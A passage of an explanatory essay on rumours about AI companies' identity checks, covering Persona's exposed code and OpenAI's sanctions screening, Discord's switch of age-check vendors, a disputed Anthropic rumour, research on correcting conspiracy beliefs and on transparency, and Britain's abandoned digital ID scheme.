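Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. The security company Malwarebytes first wrote that the software "performs" 269 checks, as quoted by Biometric Update, and later changed this to "can perform" in the updated version of *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* turned a claim that the researchers had inferred from code into an allegation that Persona was already sending data to the government. The Blaze reported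 that the researchers had found the code "in OpenAI".

Anyone making the claim about federal reporting would need to show that OpenAI had the filing tool switched on and held the credentials to use it, or produce a report that OpenAI had filed. An independent auditor could check the settings and credentials without seeing any user's data. FinCEN is unlikely to settle the matter, because individual reports are secret by law.

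A function that nobody uses today can still be a reason for concern if a Persona customer such as OpenAI can switch it on by changing a setting, because users may never notice. They can reasonably ask what would stop OpenAI from doing so. OpenAI could give them a better answer by ruling out particular functions in its contract with Persona, publishing that part of the contract and letting an auditor check the settings.

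### What Persona left unanswered

Song's explanation confirmed that OpenAI had screened people against sanctions lists. The server had been running for about a year and a half before OpenAI introduced its document check for developers. Song said large companies often screen people this way because they fear breaking sanctions law or damaging their reputation. That is plausible, but OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by explaining the screening before anyone discovered the server.

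Screening can also harm innocent people. Song wrote that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politicians are false, and that 20 watchlist entries cause over 40% of the false matches across Persona's customers. Someone who shares a name and birth date with a sanctioned person could therefore be wrongly flagged by one company after another. Song cited these figures to defend comparing faces, which helps banks dismiss false matches. But he said OpenAI didn't use it, and he didn't explain how OpenAI resolved mistakes.

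By Celeste's count, Song answered six of the researchers' 18 questions, partly answered three and left nine unanswered. He did not explain what makes a selfie "suspicious" to the software, whether people know when it compares their faces with those of public figures, or how the police could get data on someone who fails a check. These questions matter to users of every company that relies on Persona, whether or not the claims about FinCEN are true.

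### Why Discord left Persona

Discord and Persona told Fortune that their partnership had ended before the researchers found the exposed code, but many people connected the code with Discord's decision to drop Persona. In Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026), Mike Masnick presented the exposure as the latest in a series of failures that had driven Discord from one contractor to the next.

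Discord gave a different reason in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*. It had tested Persona in Britain in January and then decided that any contractor estimating age from a face must do so entirely on the user's phone. Persona did not meet that standard. Users' anger about the age checks may also have influenced Discord, since it explained the decision only after they protested.

Masnick thinks changing contractors solves nothing, whatever Discord's reason for leaving, because compulsory age checks inevitably create stores of documents and face scans that hackers will break into. Discord's 2025 breach supports the concern about documents. Estimating age on the user's phone avoids a central store of faces, but it doesn't help people who have to upload an identity document instead.

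Discord had also assured users that face scans never left their devices, which didn't fit the Persona test. Gioino found an archived help page where British users in the test were told that their information would be stored for up to seven days.

Discord decided to narrow the checks. It postponed the worldwide launch, promised to name its contractors and apologised for letting users think everyone would need a face scan. When Discord relaunched the system on 22 September 2026, it said more than 90% of users would not be asked to confirm their age, and the rest could use methods such as a credit card. It estimates most people's ages from details such as how long they have had an account and which servers they belong to, but not from their messages.

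### How Persona handled the accusation

Persona quickly fixed the problem that the rumours had right, taking the server offline 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' article. Harris, its director of security, admitted that engineers had considered whether exposing the code was dangerous but had not asked how it would look to outsiders. Persona now asks both questions in its security reviews and no longer puts internal codenames in public web addresses.

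Clearing up the confusion mattered for more than public relations, because strangers threatened some of Persona's junior engineers over the supposed link with ICE. The researchers had found the engineers' names in the code and published them. Celeste removed the names after Song asked.

Song's first emails focused on the exposed files and the threats to his staff. He did not explain the watchlist server, which mattered most to ChatGPT users, until two days after the researchers published, and said his obligations to OpenAI had delayed him. OpenAI did not immediately respond to DL News. OpenAI chose which checks to run on its users, so it should have been ready to explain them instead of leaving that to a contractor.

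Even an honest document can feed a rumour if people see it without context. Celeste posted a signed statement from Song before publishing the emails that explained it. The statement mentioned two Canadian projects, one against money laundering from cannabis sales and the other against child abuse images. Some readers thought these confirmed a secret link with the US government. Celeste accepted that posting the statement alone had been a mistake.

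### The rumour about Fable 5 and US citizens

In June 2026 a rumour spread that Anthropic would use identity checks to bring back Fable 5 for US citizens only. It was a reasonable guess at the time, because the government's order had given Anthropic a reason to find out its users' nationality, and the company's new privacy policy allowed identity checks without limiting when it could use them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
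|---|---|
| April | Anthropic starts asking some users for identity documents |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from Fable 5, and Anthropic switches it off for everyone |
| June | Anthropic's spokesperson Thariq Shihipar denies that the new privacy policy has anything to do with the blocked models |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 8 July | The new privacy policy takes effect |

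These dates are strong evidence against the rumour. The checks began two months before the order, and the model became available again a week before the new policy took effect, after the government had dropped the nationality rule. Anthropic also accepts driving licences, which do not prove US citizenship.

The motive and the broad policy were real, but there is no proof that anyone at Anthropic considered acting on them. The claim that the checks brought Fable back only for citizens was false.

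Shihipar said the checks gave flagged users a way to avoid a ban, and Anthropic could have made this explanation more convincing by publishing the dates. But the company can't use the failed rumour to dismiss every later question about nationality. The Russian passport holders who reported suspensions in October made a separate claim, which needs its own evidence and answer.

### Whether corrections change people's minds

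A good correction can work even on people who strongly believe a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with an AI model that answered their particular arguments, while others talked to the model about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened.

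The model could draw on plenty of public evidence about subjects such as the Kennedy assassination, but the facts that would have settled the claim about Persona and FinCEN were private, and better arguments can't replace them. People who suspect an AI company may also distrust a correction from its own chatbot, so the company would do better to give the evidence to independent experts and let them explain it.

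Other methods have had less success. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) reviewed 25 studies and found that most of the methods tested didn't work. Teaching people to think critically about evidence worked best, but a company can hardly do that in the middle of a dispute.

Answering a rumour may also work better before people hear it. In *Prevention is better than cure*, Jolley and Douglas (2017) gave people arguments for and against conspiracy theories about vaccines and asked whether they would vaccinate an imaginary child. The arguments against the theories made people more willing to vaccinate only if they read them before the arguments in favour. If this applies to AI safeguards, OpenAI would have gained more by disclosing its sanctions screening in 2023 than by explaining it after the researchers' article.

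### Whether transparency increases trust

Transparency does not reliably increase trust. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust. This isn't surprising, since people who learn more about an institution may learn something they dislike.

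The amount of detail in an explanation can also affect trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course whose essays were marked by other students, with software adjusting the marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how the adjustment worked. The explanation no longer helped when they also saw the original marks and the calculations. The study was small, and a disappointing mark is much less serious than losing an account. Even so, a company could give users a short explanation first and put the technical evidence on a separate page for anyone who wants to check.

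Disclosing drawbacks can raise trust even when it makes people less willing to cooperate. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid vaccine. A clear description of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

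An AI company should expect some users to refuse an identity check once they know its error rate and who holds the data. This is a drawback of disclosing those facts, especially if the check prevents serious attacks. But users who learn them from a leak may also refuse, and they will have reason to think the company hid them.

### Safety as a cover for business interests

Some people object to AI safety as a whole. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company or industry bending regulation to its own advantage.

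Anyone can test part of this accusation by working out who gains from a rule. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. The rule would protect the large company from competition, whatever its proposers intended.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California safety law that spared smaller developers. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $2 million cost would be less than 0.4% of their revenue. This is a good answer about that law, but it doesn't show that every rule Anthropic supports is equally fair to competitors. The company's hidden limits on Fable's help with AI development gave critics a better example of unfairness.

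People who claim there is a hidden plan go further. They say AI companies don't believe their own warnings and invented the danger to win the market. To show this, they would need evidence of what the companies' leaders really think, such as internal messages that describe the risks as fake. Showing that the companies profit isn't enough, because people can profit from fear of a real danger, as locksmiths do from fear of burglary. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI, have also warned that it could cause human extinction, and neither runs a company that would gain from strict rules.

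A company can sincerely support a rule that also benefits it. Critics can therefore oppose the rule without proving bad faith, and the company can't answer them just by insisting that it means well.

### Safety as a path to world government

In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, suggested that the Antichrist could take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. The Washington Post reported that, in private lectures that year, he named the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant.

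Part of the rumour that safeguards serve a secret plan for global control can be checked. Some writers on catastrophic risk have considered very intrusive forms of global control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that if a technology made mass destruction easy enough, civilisation might survive only with much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom described constant surveillance as one possibility and discussed its dangers. But he published the argument openly, so it is poor evidence of a secret plan, and it doesn't show that people who support identity checks or safety tests want what he described.

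Many proposals for international AI rules are far more limited than a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without governing the countries it inspects. A critic can judge a proposed AI agency by asking what it could inspect, whether it could punish anyone, who could overrule it and whether a country could leave. Alarming answers are a good reason to oppose the proposal, even if nobody has a hidden motive.

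Thiel is right that fear can lead people to accept too much power, as the NSA's collection of phone records after September 11 illustrates. Douthat objected that an Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Persona, which gives the firm a financial interest in identity checks. Many people treated the investment as evidence that Persona was part of a surveillance plot, but it does not show that Thiel or Palantir can see anyone's passport, and Song denied working with either of them.

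### Britain's digital identity scheme

In September 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital identity scheme that people would have to use to prove their right to work. He wanted to reduce illegal employment and make public services easier to use. In June, the research group More in Common had found that 53% of people supported digital identity cards and 19% opposed them. Just after the announcement, it found 31% in favour and 45% against.

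Several things could explain the fall. In June people were judging a general idea, but by September they were judging a compulsory plan from a very unpopular prime minister. Critics also warned that the scheme would make surveillance easier. A petition against it gathered nearly 3 million signatures, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Like the comments against the US banking rule in 1999, the signatures are a poorer guide to public opinion than polls.

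The government narrowed the plan in January 2026. Employers would still have to check that new workers had the right to work, but workers could prove it in other ways, such as with a passport. The change removed the most unpopular kind of compulsion but weakened the argument that the scheme was needed to prevent illegal work.

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abandoned the scheme in July. A spokesperson said the money would go to more urgent needs, such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years, though SC Media noted doubts about whether the government had ever fully set the money aside. As a new leader, Burnham also had an obvious reason to drop an unpopular policy, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was due to public distrust alone.

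Burnham could withdraw the scheme without giving up its main purpose, because employers still have to check whether people are allowed to work. The new system might have caught more forged documents or made those checks easier, and Britain has lost any such benefit. An AI company deciding whether to drop an identity check can make the same comparison by estimating how much misuse its other safeguards would still prevent.

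The government might also have learned more by starting with the optional version. It could have seen how many people chose to use it, and whether it caught illegal workers whom existing checks missed, before deciding whether to make it compulsory.
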